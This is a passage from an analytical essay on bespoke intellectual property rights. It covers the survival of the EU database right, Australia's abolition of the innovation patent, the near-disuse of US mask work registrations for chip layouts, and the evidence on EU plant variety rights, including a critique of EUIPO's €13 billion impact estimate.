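In a passage of the evaluation that Husovec quotes, the Commission conceded that strictly applying its own "better regulation" principles would probably mean withdrawing the right, because it had proved ineffective and had caused a good deal of litigation. But the Commission also expected "considerable resistance" to any repeal from the database industry. It expressed no preference, asked for comments by March 2006 and proposed no legislation afterwards, so the fourth option, keeping the status quo, prevailed by default.

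Abolition came up again in 2018. Communia's *Database Directive Study* (2018), a commentary by an association that campaigns for the public domain, quotes the contractor's report as saying that the Commission "may want to consider abolition". The Commission did not take up the suggestion. Its evaluation, published the same day in April, concluded that even a limited reform of the right would be "largely disproportionate".

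It reasoned that the right now covered little and caused few problems, so a small reform would not be worth the effort. A large reform would need a stronger case and broader support. Nobody had the data on how the right was working that such a case required, so in practice the lack of proof that the right did any good became a reason to keep it.

Husovec finds this reasoning close to ridiculous, at least at first sight. He argues that legislators created the right in order to produce benefits, so the test should be whether those benefits exceed the costs, and an absence of harm doesn't meet it. His criticism is fair when applied to Europe's decision to adopt the right in 1996. But abolishing an existing right also has costs, and if they are high, a government may reasonably leave a harmless law alone.

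### Why it survived

The owners' satisfaction clearly mattered in 2005, because the Commission mentioned their resistance when it discussed repeal. It probably mattered less in 2018. Among private owners who gave an opinion in the consultation, 63 per cent were positive or neutral about the balance of costs and benefits, which is not strong support. The consultation also drew few replies, and a right that few people contest can survive without a powerful lobby.

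Opposition was weak too, because the costs were hard to see. The library association EBLIDA wrote in its *Response to Commission evaluation of EU rules on databases* (2006) that Europe had coped with the directive's enormous scope "by almost totally ignoring it". Libraries had spent years linking their catalogues, each of them a database, without worrying much about ownership. In the contractor's 2017 survey, 48 per cent of users said the right caused them no additional costs, and none reported high costs. The survey may have missed users whom the right had deterred, but unreported costs create little pressure for repeal. The 2004 rulings had also already narrowed protection for the owners most likely to provoke such pressure.

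The 2018 evaluators put most weight on having the same law across the EU. The directive had replaced a patchwork of national rules, and publishers, users and experts all disliked the idea of going back. Husovec accepts that uniformity has value but objects that Europe was now united "behind a wrong solution".

He also explains why repeal might not restore the position before 1996. A directive obliges each country to pass its own law. If the EU withdrew the directive, the German and French statutes would stay in force until the German and French parliaments repealed them. Some countries would probably repeal theirs, others would keep the right, and a few might expand it. The right could survive even in countries that had never protected unoriginal databases before 1996. To prevent this, the EU would have to pass another law forbidding national database rights, so it would need a political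 majority for a ban as well as for repeal.

Britain's experience supports his point. It left the EU's single market at the end of 2020 and no longer had to follow the directive, but it kept a database right of its own. Inertia and contented owners seem to have been enough to preserve the right. Harmonisation with the EU can't be the reason, since British databases made after that date no longer qualify for the European right.

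Property law may also explain why the right was never repealed. Article 17 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property and allows the state to take property only in the public interest and for fair compensation. A publisher whose right had ten years left could argue that abolition took its property. In Husovec's view, such guarantees limit how freely a parliament can shorten or abolish a right it promised for decades. But an essay on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship, concludes that these guarantees will not stop a legislature from abolishing rights that have failed to produce their intended benefits.

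Property law does little to explain why the right was never repealed. The Commission's 2018 conclusions rely on harmonisation and the small number of complaints, and they don't mention constitutional property. Property law has more influence on how a right is changed. A court that interprets a right narrowly doesn't formally take anything away, because it declares what the law always meant. This is how BHB lost a business it had valued at £100 million a year. A parliament that abolished the same right by statute would have faced a harder argument about compensation.

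### How Australia abolished a right

Australia has shown that a legislature can end an intellectual property right after bad reviews. In 2001 it introduced the innovation patent, a cheaper, eight-year patent meant for small firms with modest inventions. It required less of an advance than an ordinary patent, and the patent office granted it without a full examination, which the owner needed only before suing for infringement.

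Official reviewers concluded that Australia's innovation patent did little for the small firms it was supposed to help. In 2015, after the patent office had studied its economic effects, the government's Advisory Council on Intellectual Property recommended abolishing it. The Productivity Commission, an independent public body that advises on economic policy, did the same in 2016. Parliament passed the necessary law in 2020, and Australia stopped accepting new applications in August 2021, except some derived from earlier filings. Existing innovation patents kept their full term, and the last will expire in 2029.

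Several things made this easier than repealing the database right. The patent office had a register, so reviewers could see who applied, who applied for a second patent and who let a patent lapse. One national parliament could end the scheme, with no separate laws in member states to amend or repeal afterwards. Inventors could still apply for an ordinary patent. Even so, the statute came about five years after the first recommendation.

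The phase-out also shows how a legislature can avoid most of the property problem, since no owner lost a patent early. The EU could do the same by refusing the right to databases made after a set date and letting existing 15-year terms run out. It would also have to end the rule that restarts the term after a substantial new investment, or databases that are updated every day would stay protected indefinitely. Their publishers would have the most to lose and would probably fight hardest over that change.

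## Why is the US right in chip layouts hardly used?

In fiscal 2025, chip companies registered seven mask works in the United States. The most likely reason is that changes in technology removed the problem Congress meant to solve in 1984. At that time, a copyist could photograph a rival's chip and make new masks from the pictures, but that stopped being a practical way to produce an advanced chip. Patents gave companies better protection against rivals who redesigned a chip instead of copying it, and the chip statute expressly allows redesign. The evidence for this is limited to registration counts, a few lawsuits and scholarship, because no government appears to have published a full evaluation of the right.

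### Making a chip and copying one

Work on a new chip began with a schematic, a drawing of how the transistors connect. In 1984 the schematic of a complex chip often filled twenty sheets of paper, according to the House Judiciary Committee. Turning it into physical shapes was slow and very expensive. A layout engineer worked largely by trial and error and packed the shapes as tightly as possible, because smaller chips meant more chips from each silicon wafer.

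The finished layout went onto a set of masks, which were glass plates with clear and opaque areas. For each mask, the factory went through the same cycle:

1. Workers coated the wafer with silicon dioxide and covered that with a thin film of rubber, known as resist.
2. They placed the mask over the wafer and shone ultraviolet light through it, which hardened the rubber beneath the clear areas.
3. A solvent washed away the rubber that had stayed soft.
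4. Hydrofluoric acid dissolved the silicon dioxide wherever no rubber covered it.
5. Workers removed the remaining rubber, leaving the mask's pattern etched into the surface.

Other steps added metal wiring, or mixed in elements such as boron to change how well the silicon conducted electricity. After eight to twelve masks, the wafer held several hundred identical chips, which the factory sawed apart.

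Copyists worked backward from the finished chip. They opened the package, photographed the top layer, stripped it off with chemicals and photographed the one below. With a full set of photographs, they could make new masks without understanding the circuit. The committee estimated that this took several months and cost less than $50,000, while developing a single new chip could cost $100 million. This 2,000-to-one ratio is based on the most expensive designs and leaves out the copyist's manufacturing costs.

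### What Congress enacted

The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act defines a mask work as a series of related images that represent the three-dimensional pattern of a chip's layers. Every chip consists of lines and rectangles, so the originality that the Act requires lies in how the designer arranged them. A combination of stock designs qualifies only if the combination itself is original. Unlike a patent applicant, the designer doesn't have to show an inventive step.

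The owner can stop others from reproducing the layout and from importing or distributing chips that contain it. The ten-year term starts when the owner registers the layout or first sells the chip, whichever comes first. Registration is easy because the examiner doesn't search for earlier designs. The remedies are generous. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's text of the statute, a successful owner can recover its losses and the infringer's profits, or choose an award of up to $250,000 for each layout. The maximum equivalent award for copyright was $50,000 when the statute passed.

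Congress also protected innocent buyers. A computer maker that unknowingly buys pirated chips owes nothing for those it resells before learning of the owner's right, and a reasonable royalty on any it resells afterwards.

The most important limit on the right is the exception for reverse engineering, or taking chips apart to study them. Anyone may reproduce a protected layout to teach, analyse or evaluate it, and may then use what they learned in their own original layout.

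Suppose a company sells a chip that controls a printer. A competitor that photographs the chip's layers and makes masks directly from the photographs infringes the right. But the competitor may use the same photographs to work out the circuit, draw its own layout, and sell a chip that fits the same socket and does the same job. The committee wanted this to be legal. Industry witnesses had testified that companies routinely studied each other's chips this way, and that customers often needed a "second source", another supplier of an interchangeable part.

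The new layout may look much like the old one, as long as it results from substantial study. The same layout could therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on how the designer arrived at it. The committee expected courts to rely heavily on the "paper trail", the records produced during a genuine redesign.

### "A piece of semiconductor material"

The committee described its bill as "drafted flexibly so as not to freeze into place existing technologies", but nine years later Goldberg argued that the law had frozen them in place.

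A semiconductor chip product must have at least two layers of material placed on, or removed from, "a piece of semiconductor material" in a predetermined pattern, and it must be intended to perform electronic circuitry functions. Goldberg listed several products that might fail one of these conditions even though manufacturers made them, or soon would, with the same masking techniques.

| Product | On a piece of semiconductor material? | Electronic circuitry? | Protected? |
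|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chip on a silicon wafer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flat-panel display on glass | No | Arguably | Probably not |
| Miniature motor etched from silicon | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Transistors in thin silicon grown on an insulator | Doubtful | Yes | Uncertain |

All of these products took skill to design, and a copyist could work out the design from the finished object. Goldberg saw no principled reason to protect only some of them. He suggested that the relevant technology was the use of masks on any base material, which would have covered every product in the table.

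Some of the exclusions were deliberate. The committee wanted to cover chips as people generally understood them, and it named magnetic films and printed circuit boards as products outside the bill. It wanted the law to be flexible enough to cover new semiconductor materials as well as silicon, germanium and gallium arsenide, but it did not allow for the possibility that designers would build circuits on materials other than semiconductors or use masks to make things other than circuits. A wider definition would also have given rights to industries that had not asked for them.

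The narrow definition matters for displays and tiny motors, but it doesn't explain why chip companies have almost stopped registering their layouts. Most processors and memory chips are still made from silicon wafers, so their makers can use the right. Even modern chips with transistors on an insulating layer usually have more silicon underneath, so they seem to fit the wording too.

### From a thousand registrations to seven

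Expectations were high at first. A senator, a congressman and chip industry representatives attended a ceremony for the first submission on 7 January 1985, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 Implemented in the Copyright Office*. A new Mask Work Unit had processed more than 1,600 claims by June and completed 916 registrations that fiscal year, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report of the Register of Copyrights* (1986). Part of this early volume was a backlog, because owners had until July 1985 to register chips that had gone on sale between July 1983 and the passage of the Act.

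Registrations stayed at about that level for at least two more years, with 996 mask works in 1986 and 963 in 1987. These figures are the differences between the totals in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Registrations, 1870–2002*, which leaves out mask works for those years, and the totals in later reports, which include them. JD Supra's *The War That Never Happened*, citing a study in the *Texas Law Review*, puts the total for 2008 to 2012 at a little over 1,000, roughly what the office had once registered in a single year.

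The later figures in the table come from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Fiscal 2010 Annual Report*, *Annual Report 2020*, *Annual Report 2023*, *Annual Report 2024* and *Annual Report FY 2025*. The table also includes boat hulls, which have had their own bespoke right since 1998.

| Fiscal year | Mask works | Vessel hull designs | All registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 916 | – | 540,081 |
| 1986 | 996 | – | 561,208 |
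| 1987 | 963 | – | 582,239 |
| 2010 | 346 | 61 | 636,527 |
| 2020 | 28 | 19 | 367,307 |
| 2023 | 16 | 32 | 441,526 |
| 2024 | 2 | 11 | 424,155 |
| 2025 | 7 | 7 | 415,780 |

Between 1986 and 2025, registrations of all kinds fell by 26 per cent, while registrations of mask works fell by more than 99 per cent. A general loss of interest in registration therefore explains very little of the decline in mask work registrations.

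Cost doesn't explain the low use either. The office collected $1,050 in mask work fees in 2025, or $150 per registration. Owners also have to prepare drawings or other material that identifies the layout, but this is a small expense for a company that has spent millions of dollars on a chip. If companies seriously feared copying, registration would be a very cheap way to protect themselves.

### Two owners who won in court

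Few disputes under the Act have reached a judgment. In the best-known case, Brooktree sued Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) in 1988 over chips that produce colours on computer screens. A memory cell of ten transistors, repeated thousands of times, covered most of Brooktree's chip. In its defence, AMD produced a long paper trail showing that it had spent years and a great deal of money on its own version.

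The paper trail AMD relied on showed that its designer had tried other arrangements without success, looked at Brooktree's chip again and then adopted the same ten-transistor layout. The jury found that AMD had infringed both Brooktree's mask works and its patents, and awarded about $25 million. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 1992. It ruled that copying an important part of a layout can infringe even if the rest is different, and that a paper trail doesn't automatically prove legitimate reverse engineering. But it didn't set a percentage, so designers still couldn't know exactly how much of a layout they had to change.

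Altera v Clear Logic concerned a different kind of competition. Altera sold programmable chips, which customers configured with its software. Clear Logic used the files this software produced to make cheaper chips with the customer's configuration permanently built in. Altera argued that Clear Logic had copied how transistors were grouped and placed on Altera's chips. Clear Logic replied that this arrangement was only an idea, which the Act doesn't protect. A jury sided with Altera, and in 2005 another federal appeals court upheld the verdict, which brought Altera more than $30 million.

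These cases show that the right could be valuable to an owner who used it, but not how often it would have succeeded, since companies tend to sue when their evidence is strong. Lawyers would probably have advised a company not to sue if its competitor had carefully redrawn the layout.

### The Washington Treaty

American chip companies also needed protection abroad, and Congress tried to get it through reciprocity. The Secretary of Commerce could let foreign companies register in the United States if their governments were making progress toward similar laws. In June 1985 the secretary did this for companies from Japan, Britain, Australia, the Netherlands and Canada. By the time Goldberg wrote, 19 countries had temporary access. He called the method "arm-twisting" but conceded that it had achieved some results.

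Diplomats completed the Treaty on Intellectual Property in Respect of Integrated Circuits in Washington in May 1989, under the auspices of WIPO. A year later, only Egypt, Ghana, Guatemala, India, Liberia, China, Yugoslavia and Zambia had signed, and none of them was a major chip producer at the time. The United States, Japan and the European Community refused to sign.

The United States objected that the treaty required only eight years of protection, gave governments wide power to impose compulsory licences, and was too lenient toward people who innocently sold copied chips. It also objected that the treaty did not specifically protect a layout once the chip was inside a finished product, so a country might have had to let in a computer containing copied chips while blocking the same chips shipped on their own.

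The treaty never came into force, but negotiators wrote its main provisions into TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's intellectual property agreement, which took effect in 1995. They raised the minimum term to ten years and required sellers who had unknowingly bought infringing chips to pay a royalty on remaining stock after receiving notice. Members of the organization now have to protect chip layouts, although poorer countries had extra time to comply.

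The lack of a treaty may have made the right less attractive in its early years, but it can't explain the later decline, because American registrations kept falling after most of the world had agreed to protect layouts.

### Why companies stopped registering

Changes in chip technology best fit the timing of the decline. Around 1980, a copyist could reuse a photographed layout almost unchanged. As features shrank, designers increasingly tuned each layout to a particular factory's manufacturing process. An exact copy made with a different process might not work, so copyists had to analyse and adapt the design, which made copying much less profitable. The number of transistors on an advanced chip also rose from about 100,000 in the early 1980s to more than a million by 1993, and is now in the tens of billions.

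Goldberg reported that reverse engineering had become cheaper, which seems to contradict this. Specialist companies would strip a chip and supply images of its layers for $10,000 to $30,000, and one sold ready-made reports on popular chips for under $2,000. But those prices covered only examining a chip, and a buyer of the images still had to produce one that worked. Software could help by deriving the logic from the images and feeding it into design tools, which would generate a somewhat different layout. The result was a redesign, which the Act permits. As technology made this legal form of copying cheaper, it also made the illegal form less useful.

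Goldberg therefore thought the exception had defeated the right. A competitor could buy a ready-made paper trail, use software to vary the design and undersell the original company. His argument explains why a right that seemed useful in 1984 might have looked weak ten years later. But the exception alone can't explain the decline, because it was already in the statute when companies were registering nearly a thousand layouts a year. AMD's loss also suggests that a paper trail protected copyists less than he feared.

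The law professor Pamela Samuelson and the economist Suzanne Scotchmer defended the exception in *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* (2002). They accepted that competitors could study a chip and bring out a compatible one, but thought this was good policy because a competitor had to spend time and money on its own design. The original company would have the market to itself in the meantime, and customers would eventually benefit from competition and any improvements.

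Whether they or Goldberg are right depends largely on how long a redesign takes. Suppose a chip costs $20 million to design and earns $2 million a month until a competitor arrives. If a competitor can copy it in four months, the company earns only $8 million, too little to justify designing the chip. If the law forces the competitor to spend 15 months on a redesign, the company earns $30 million and has good reason to go ahead. But if better software cuts the redesign to eight months, the company earns only $16 million, and Goldberg's worry is justified.

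Investment in chip design kept growing for decades after companies had almost stopped registering their layouts. That counts against the idea that designers couldn't recover their costs without a stronger layout right. It doesn't prove that the exception struck the right balance, since companies had other kinds of protection.

Patents were the most important of these. *The Patent Paradox Revisited* (Hall and Ziedonis, 2001) found that American chip companies roughly doubled their patenting per dollar of research spending between 1982 and 1992. American courts had become friendlier to patent owners, and companies wanted large portfolios to bargain with when a competitor threatened to sue. A patent on a circuit can stop a competitor that redraws the layout, which a mask work right usually can't. Brooktree sued for infringement of both kinds of right. Companies could also keep their manufacturing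 methods secret, since a finished chip reveals much less about how it was made than about its layout.

Many layouts are still too routine to patent, so patents don't completely replace the layout right. But a company may not need to protect a routine layout if it can patent the circuit or release a better chip before anyone finishes copying the old one.

Deterrence may have helped to keep lawsuits rare in the 1980s, when owners registered nearly a thousand layouts a year. Deterrence can't explain much today, because hardly any layout stays protected after the two years allowed for registration, and a copyist can check the public register to see whether a layout is registered.

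Even so, low registration figures slightly understate the right's current value. An owner can wait to see whether anyone copies the chip, register it within the two-year deadline and then sue over copying that has already happened. Some companies may rely on this. But waiting saves only a small fee, and an owner who discovers the copying in the third year has lost the right. Companies that take this risk presumably don't expect anyone to copy the layout.

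The difficulty of exact copying is probably enough to explain why nobody registers layouts for the most advanced chips. It is a weaker explanation for simple power and sensor chips, which manufacturers often make with older processes that many factories can match. Patents, short product lives and the ease of lawful redesign probably matter more for those chips.

### Why China registers thousands

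China has had a layout right since 2001, and companies there use it far more than US companies have ever used theirs. China's national intellectual property office issued about 13,000 registrations in 2021.

Chinese companies have financial reasons to register layouts, apart from protection against copying. A business that the government recognises as a "high and new technology enterprise" pays corporate income tax at 15 per cent instead of the usual 25. Its intellectual property counts towards recognition, and the official scoring guidelines put layout rights in the top category with invention patents. A layout registration is much easier to obtain than an invention patent because examiners don't test it for an inventive step. Some local governments have also paid companies directly for registering layouts.

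For a company with a taxable profit of 10 million yuan, the lower rate saves 1 million yuan a year. The company must meet other conditions, such as a minimum level of research spending, but a few layout registrations can help it qualify even if nobody would want to copy its chips.

Incentives probably don't explain all of China's registrations. China has many young design companies, and its courts do enforce the right. In 2014 a Shanghai appeals court upheld an award of 3.2 million yuan to a maker of chips for electricity meters after a competitor copied parts of its layout. Copying is still profitable for relatively simple chips like these. The Chinese figures are good evidence that companies respond to subsidies and tax breaks, but they will remain weak evidence that companies value the right itself until someone compares registrations in places or years with and without the incentives.

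Australia and Britain protect chip layouts automatically, so they have no registrations to count, and use of the right there is as hard to measure as use of the EU database right.

### Congress reviewed boat hulls but not chips

The American right in boat hulls also began with a complaint about cheap copying. A boatbuilder could buy a competitor's fibreglass boat, make a mould from the hull and produce copies without paying for any design work. Florida banned the practice, but in 1989 the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it conflicted with federal patent policy. In 1997 the head of the Copyright Office, Marybeth Peters, testified on an earlier bill and pointed to a long-standing gap in the legal protection of designs (*Statement of Marybeth Peters*, 1997). Congress created a federal right in 1998.

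Congress was more cautious with the hull right than it had been with chips, setting it to expire after two years unless renewed. In 1999, Congress made the right permanent and at the same time ordered a study of whether it worked (Federal Register, 2003). The Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office delivered their report in November 2003 (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Office and Patent and Trademark Office Deliver Report to Congress*, 2003).

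The report concluded that it was too early to judge the effect on the boating industry. Fryer (2005), in *Update on Vessel Hull Design Protection Act*, read this as a recommendation to keep the law. Because the expiry date had already been removed, the right continued automatically. Otherwise, supporters would have had to persuade Congress to renew it on this inconclusive evidence. Registrations fell from 61 in 2010 to seven in 2025.

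The hull figures help test the technological explanation for chips. Copying a fibreglass hull with a mould is no harder than it was in 1998, yet boatbuilders rarely register their designs either. A bespoke right can evidently go unused even when copying stays easy. The comparison is rough, though, because far fewer companies design boats than chips, and seven hulls may be a larger share of the designs that could qualify.

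The chip statute has had no comparable review. In 1984 the House committee asked officials to follow developments abroad and prepare for a possible review of the law's international aspects, but it didn't ask them to study whether the right would increase investment in chips. Australia's Productivity Commission reviewed the country's whole intellectual property system in 2016, but its main proposals concerned patents and copyright, and it didn't estimate how the layout right had affected chip design.

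## Why are plant variety rights used, and do they improve plant breeding?

Breeders use plant variety rights because plants still reproduce themselves at almost no cost, as they did when governments agreed on the right in 1961. In 2025, the EU's plant variety office received 2,897 applications, while chip companies registered seven layouts in the United States. It is much less clear whether the right leads to better plants. The official European study credits the right with €13 billion of extra economic output, but it assumes that the varieties covered would not have improved at all since 1995 without the right. A detailed independent study of the American law found no effect on wheat yields.

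### A product that copies itself

A wheat plant fertilises itself, so its seeds are genetically almost identical to it, and saved seed performs about as well as bought seed. American farmers could therefore replant saved seed without paying the breeder, and *Flowers of Invention* (Moscona, 2026) reports that in 1982 they sowed more than 90 per cent of their wheat area this way.

Growers copy roses by grafting. *Did Plant Patents Create the American Rose?* (Moser and Rhode, 2012) describes how one plant could give 10 grafts by January, 100 by March and 1,000 by May. Developing a new rose took up to twelve years, and fewer than one seedling in 1,000 succeeded commercially. In the 1910s the American nursery Stark Brothers put a cage with a burglar alarm around its first Golden Delicious apple tree to keep competitors from stealing cuttings. Once the nursery began selling trees, competitors could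 take cuttings from those instead.

Some crops give breeders biological protection against farmers saving seed. A maize breeder makes a hybrid by crossing two inbred parent lines, and keeps both lines. Where one parent has two copies of one version of a gene (AA) and the other has two copies of another (aa), every hybrid plant is Aa, but only half of the hybrid's offspring will be. With 26 such genes, the chance that a saved seed matches the hybrid at all of them is one in 67 million. Plants grown from saved seed are uneven and yield less, so farmers buy new seed every year. In 1982, American farmers sowed only 5 per cent of their maize area with saved seed.

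Hybrids are practical in maize because its male and female flowers grow on different parts of the plant, so breeders can easily control the cross. A wheat flower contains both sexes, and hybrid wheat is still rare. A legal right should therefore matter more to wheat breeders than to maize breeders.

### The convention and the regulation

The United States acted first, with the Plant Patent Act of 1930, which gave 17 years of protection to plants that growers multiply from cuttings, buds or grafts, such as roses and fruit trees. Congress left out seed crops because plant scientists argued that new varieties would not stay genetically stable. It also left out potatoes, possibly to avoid private monopolies over a staple food.

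European governments chose a separate right instead of a patent. In Paris in 1961 they adopted the International Convention for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants, which set up an organisation known by its French initials, UPOV. A breeder had to show that a variety was new, different from others, uniform and stable, but did not have to show an inventive step. Governments revised the convention in 1972, 1978 and 1991, and UPOV had 78 members by November 2021, according to EUIPO's *Impact of the Community Plant Variety Rights System on the EU Economy* (2022). Trade law helped the convention spread, because the World Trade Organization's intellectual property agreement requires members to protect plant varieties with patents, an effective bespoke right, or both.

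The United States passed its own Plant Variety Protection Act for seed crops in 1970. In the EU, Regulation 2100/94 created a single right valid in every member state. The Community Plant Variety Office (CPVO) in Angers, France, has run the system since 1995 and funds itself. Twenty-three member states also have national rights, but a breeder can't use a national right and the EU right for the same variety at the same time.

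### How one daisy went through the system

Jørn Hansson registered Lemon Symphony, an African daisy, with the Community Plant Variety Office (CPVO). BDK Advokati's *Plant Variety Rights*, a law firm's account of the long dispute that followed, dates the grant of plant variety rights to April 1999. A breeder has to pass four tests to get these rights.

- Novelty: the breeder has not been selling the variety for more than a year in the EU, or four years elsewhere (six for trees and vines). This is looser than novelty in patent law, where any earlier publication can be fatal.
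- Distinctness: the variety differs clearly from every other known variety in at least one characteristic.
- Uniformity: the plants of the variety are sufficiently alike.
- Stability: the variety stays the same after repeated propagation.

The CPVO sends the plants to a national examination office, which grows them beside similar varieties and records features such as leaf shape, flower colour and the angle of the shoots. Practical problems can delay the examination. According to a UPOV document, one examination centre discovered that the trees it had received for the apple variety Gala Schnitzer had a virus. The dispute over whether the breeder could send healthy trees went to the EU courts.

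None of the four tests measures a variety's quality, and according to the regulation's preamble, the characteristics examined need not have economic importance. A wheat variety can therefore qualify for protection even if it yields no more than existing varieties. Separate seed laws require a new variety of an agricultural crop to show its value for cultivation and use in several years of official trials before anyone can sell it in the EU. This requirement doesn't apply to flowers or vegetables.

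Once the CPVO grants the right, the holder controls the production and sale of seeds, cuttings and other propagating material for 25 years, or 30 for trees, vines and potatoes. The holder pays an annual fee to keep the right.

In November 2001 Ralf Schräder applied for a right in Sumost 01, a daisy of the same species. Hansson sued a company that was growing and selling Sumost 01 in Germany, and also objected to Schräder's application. The CPVO refused the application because it could not clearly tell the two daisies apart. Schräder then tried to have Hansson's right cancelled but lost at the Court of Justice in 2015, sixteen years after that right was granted.

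If Schräder had crossed Lemon Symphony with another daisy and obtained a clearly different plant, he could have sold it without asking or paying Hansson. This freedom is called the breeders' exemption. Breeders want it because every new variety starts from existing ones, and the best starting material is usually a variety that already sells well.

The exemption doesn't cover an "essentially derived" variety, which keeps nearly all the original's characteristics. A grower might notice a branch with paler petals on a protected rose and grow new plants from it. The grower can register the pale rose if it is distinct, but needs the original breeder's permission to sell it.

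The American law had no such limit until 1994. Alston and Venner (2000), in *The Effects of the U.S. Plant Variety Protection Act on Wheat Genetic Improvement*, report that a single soybean genotype appeared as 30 different varieties in Iowa's public trials that year. One soybean variety apparently won protection because its flowers were a different colour, which doesn't matter to a soybean farmer. Near-copies reduce the reward for real improvements, because a competitor can soon sell almost the same plant.

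### Who pays for saved seed?

EU law lets farmers save seed of protected varieties for about twenty listed species, including wheat, barley, potatoes and oilseed rape, as long as they sow it on their own farms and the variety isn't a hybrid. They must pay the breeder a reduced fee, which is half the normal licence fee unless the two sides agree on another rate. Small farmers, defined as those whose land would produce no more than 92 tonnes of cereals, pay nothing.

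Suppose the licence fee for a wheat variety is €80 per tonne of seed. A farmer who saves 20 tonnes owes €800 instead of the full €1,600. To collect it, the breeder first has to find out that the farmer saved the seed, which is hard because wheat fields look much alike. In 2003 the Court of Justice ruled that breeders can demand information from a farmer only if they have some indication that the farmer has used the variety.

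The penalties are also mild. In 2012, the Court decided in *Geistbeck and Another v Saatgut-Treuhandverwaltungs GmbH* that German farmers who had saved more seed than they declared owed the company that collects breeders' fees the full licence fee on the undeclared seed, but not the cost of monitoring them. The farmer in the example would pay €1,600 if caught and nothing otherwise. Leaving aside legal costs and any further damages, hiding the seed is cheaper on average if the chance of being caught is less than 50%. In 2023, the Court also struck down a rule that set minimum damages for deliberate repeat offenders at four times the licence fee.

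Breeders consider this the weakest part of the system. In *CPVR Evaluation*, written for the seed industry association Euroseeds, Garbato calls the EU right the most reliable and cost-effective way to protect a variety across Europe, but warns that poor enforcement on saved seed puts innovation in the affected crops at risk. Small farmers' organisations such as European Coordination Via Campesina regard saving seed as a right that farmers had long before commercial breeders existed, and they object to paying for it at all.

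Economists don't yet know how much is at stake in the dispute over the exemption for saved seed. EUIPO's review describes the research as a work in progress, with little known about what farmers' own seed networks contribute to output. The disputed crops are also those whose breeders would be most exposed without any right, so the dispute concerns the cases where the law matters most.

### Thirty years of applications

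By the end of 2025, breeders had filed 87,727 applications for the EU right and the CPVO had granted 70,467, according to the office's annual statistics (CPVO, 2026).

| Year | Applications | Grants | Rights given up, as a share of those in force a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,480 | 2,860 | 6.9% |
| 2022 | 3,196 | 2,962 | 5.6% |
| 2023 | 2,866 | 2,718 | 6.7% |
| 2024 | 3,268 | 2,605 | 6.1% |
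| 2025 | 2,897 | 2,762 | 6.2% |

Applications were 17 per cent lower in 2025 than in 2021, but they partly recovered in between, so it's too early to call this a lasting decline. EUIPO's counts for individual crops add up to about 30,700 protected varieties at the time of its study.

The last column is probably better evidence of value than the number of applications, because breeders have to pay every year to keep a right. If they give up about 6 per cent of their rights each year, roughly half are still in force after ten years. Breeders would be unlikely to keep paying for that long if the rights were worthless to them.

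Ornamental plants account for just over half of all applications since 1995. They are easy to copy from cuttings, and growers have no exemption that lets them save plants for propagation. Maize has the most applications of any species in the register, at 6,452, even though seed saved from a hybrid does not breed true. A competitor who gets hold of the parent lines can still reproduce the hybrid, and a right in those lines helps the breeder if that happens.

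Registration also adds little cost or effort for breeders of field crops and vegetables, because they need the tests for distinctness, uniformity and stability anyway before they can sell a variety. Small businesses and individuals make up more than 90 per cent of holders and own 60 per cent of the rights in force, according to EUIPO. Kangxin's *European Commission publishes study on IP and agricultural biotechnology*, a republished blog post, reports that people interviewed for a Commission study found variety rights cheaper than patents and well understood by breeders.

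### What the official studies assumed

The first official evaluation, European Commission (2011), covered 1995 to 2011. Two consultancies, GHK Consulting and ADAS UK, wrote it for the Commission's health directorate. According to EUIPO's summary, they concluded that the EU right had stimulated breeding. They noted that applications and grants were rising, and that breeders and most growers they surveyed said the right encouraged the development of new varieties.

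Both kinds of evidence are weak. Some of the rise in applications presumably came from breeders who would otherwise have registered in several countries and now needed only one right. The breeders' answers are weak for the same reason as the database makers' answers, and growers could only guess what breeders would have done without the right. The consultants found it hard to say what the system had contributed to European agriculture because data on the seed market were inconsistent.

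The 2022 study was an attempt to quantify this. EUIPO, which runs the EU's trade mark system, published it jointly with the CPVO, the office whose work the study assesses. *Economic and environmental impact of the Community Plant Variety Rights System*, by the German consultancy HFFA Research, states that EUIPO commissioned the consultancy's team to contribute, and that the team did much of the work on the literature review, the method and the results for farmers. Euroseeds and two other breeders' associations also gave input before publication.

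The calculation for wheat went as follows.

1. The researchers took the growth in EU wheat yields from 1995 to 2019 and adjusted it for changes in inputs such as fertiliser, which left the part due to innovation.
2. They collected 527 estimates from 124 sources of how much of such growth comes from breeding, and dropped the extreme ones. The average for wheat was 67.3 per cent.
3. Breeding therefore added 0.96 per cent a year to wheat yields. Over 24 years this compounds to about 26 per cent, so without it the 2020 harvest would have been 20.5 per cent smaller.
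4. Of the 4,137 registered wheat varieties, 1,401 had the EU right, or 33.9 per cent. The researchers attributed that share of the loss to the right, which gives 6.95 per cent.

They fed such figures into a model of world farm markets to estimate the effects on trade, prices and income. The table gives the results for output.

| | Output lost in 2020 without any breeding progress since 1995 | Varieties with the EU right | Loss attributed to the right |
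|---|---|---|---|
| Arable crops | 22.6% | 25.3% | 6.4% |
| Fruit | 22.4% | 12.3% | 2.6% |
| Vegetables | 26.0% | 18.7% | 4.7% |
| Ornamentals | 15.6% | 96.8% | 15.1% |

EUIPO used these losses to calculate the €13 billion, along with almost 90,000 jobs on farms and in horticulture and a cut of 62 million tonnes a year in greenhouse gas emissions.

The problem is the fourth step, which attributes all the breeding progress in protected varieties to the right. This assumes that breeders would have stopped improving those varieties in 1995 without it. But most member states already had national variety rights, public institutes also breed crops, and hybrids had their own protection. The study provides a useful measure of what breeding achieved in varieties with the EU right, but it doesn't show how much of that progress the law caused.

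Under a less extreme counterfactual, in which breeders of protected wheat would still have made four-fifths of their yearly progress, the loss without the right falls from 6.95 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. If they would have made all of it using national rights, the loss is zero. The study provides no basis for choosing between these figures.

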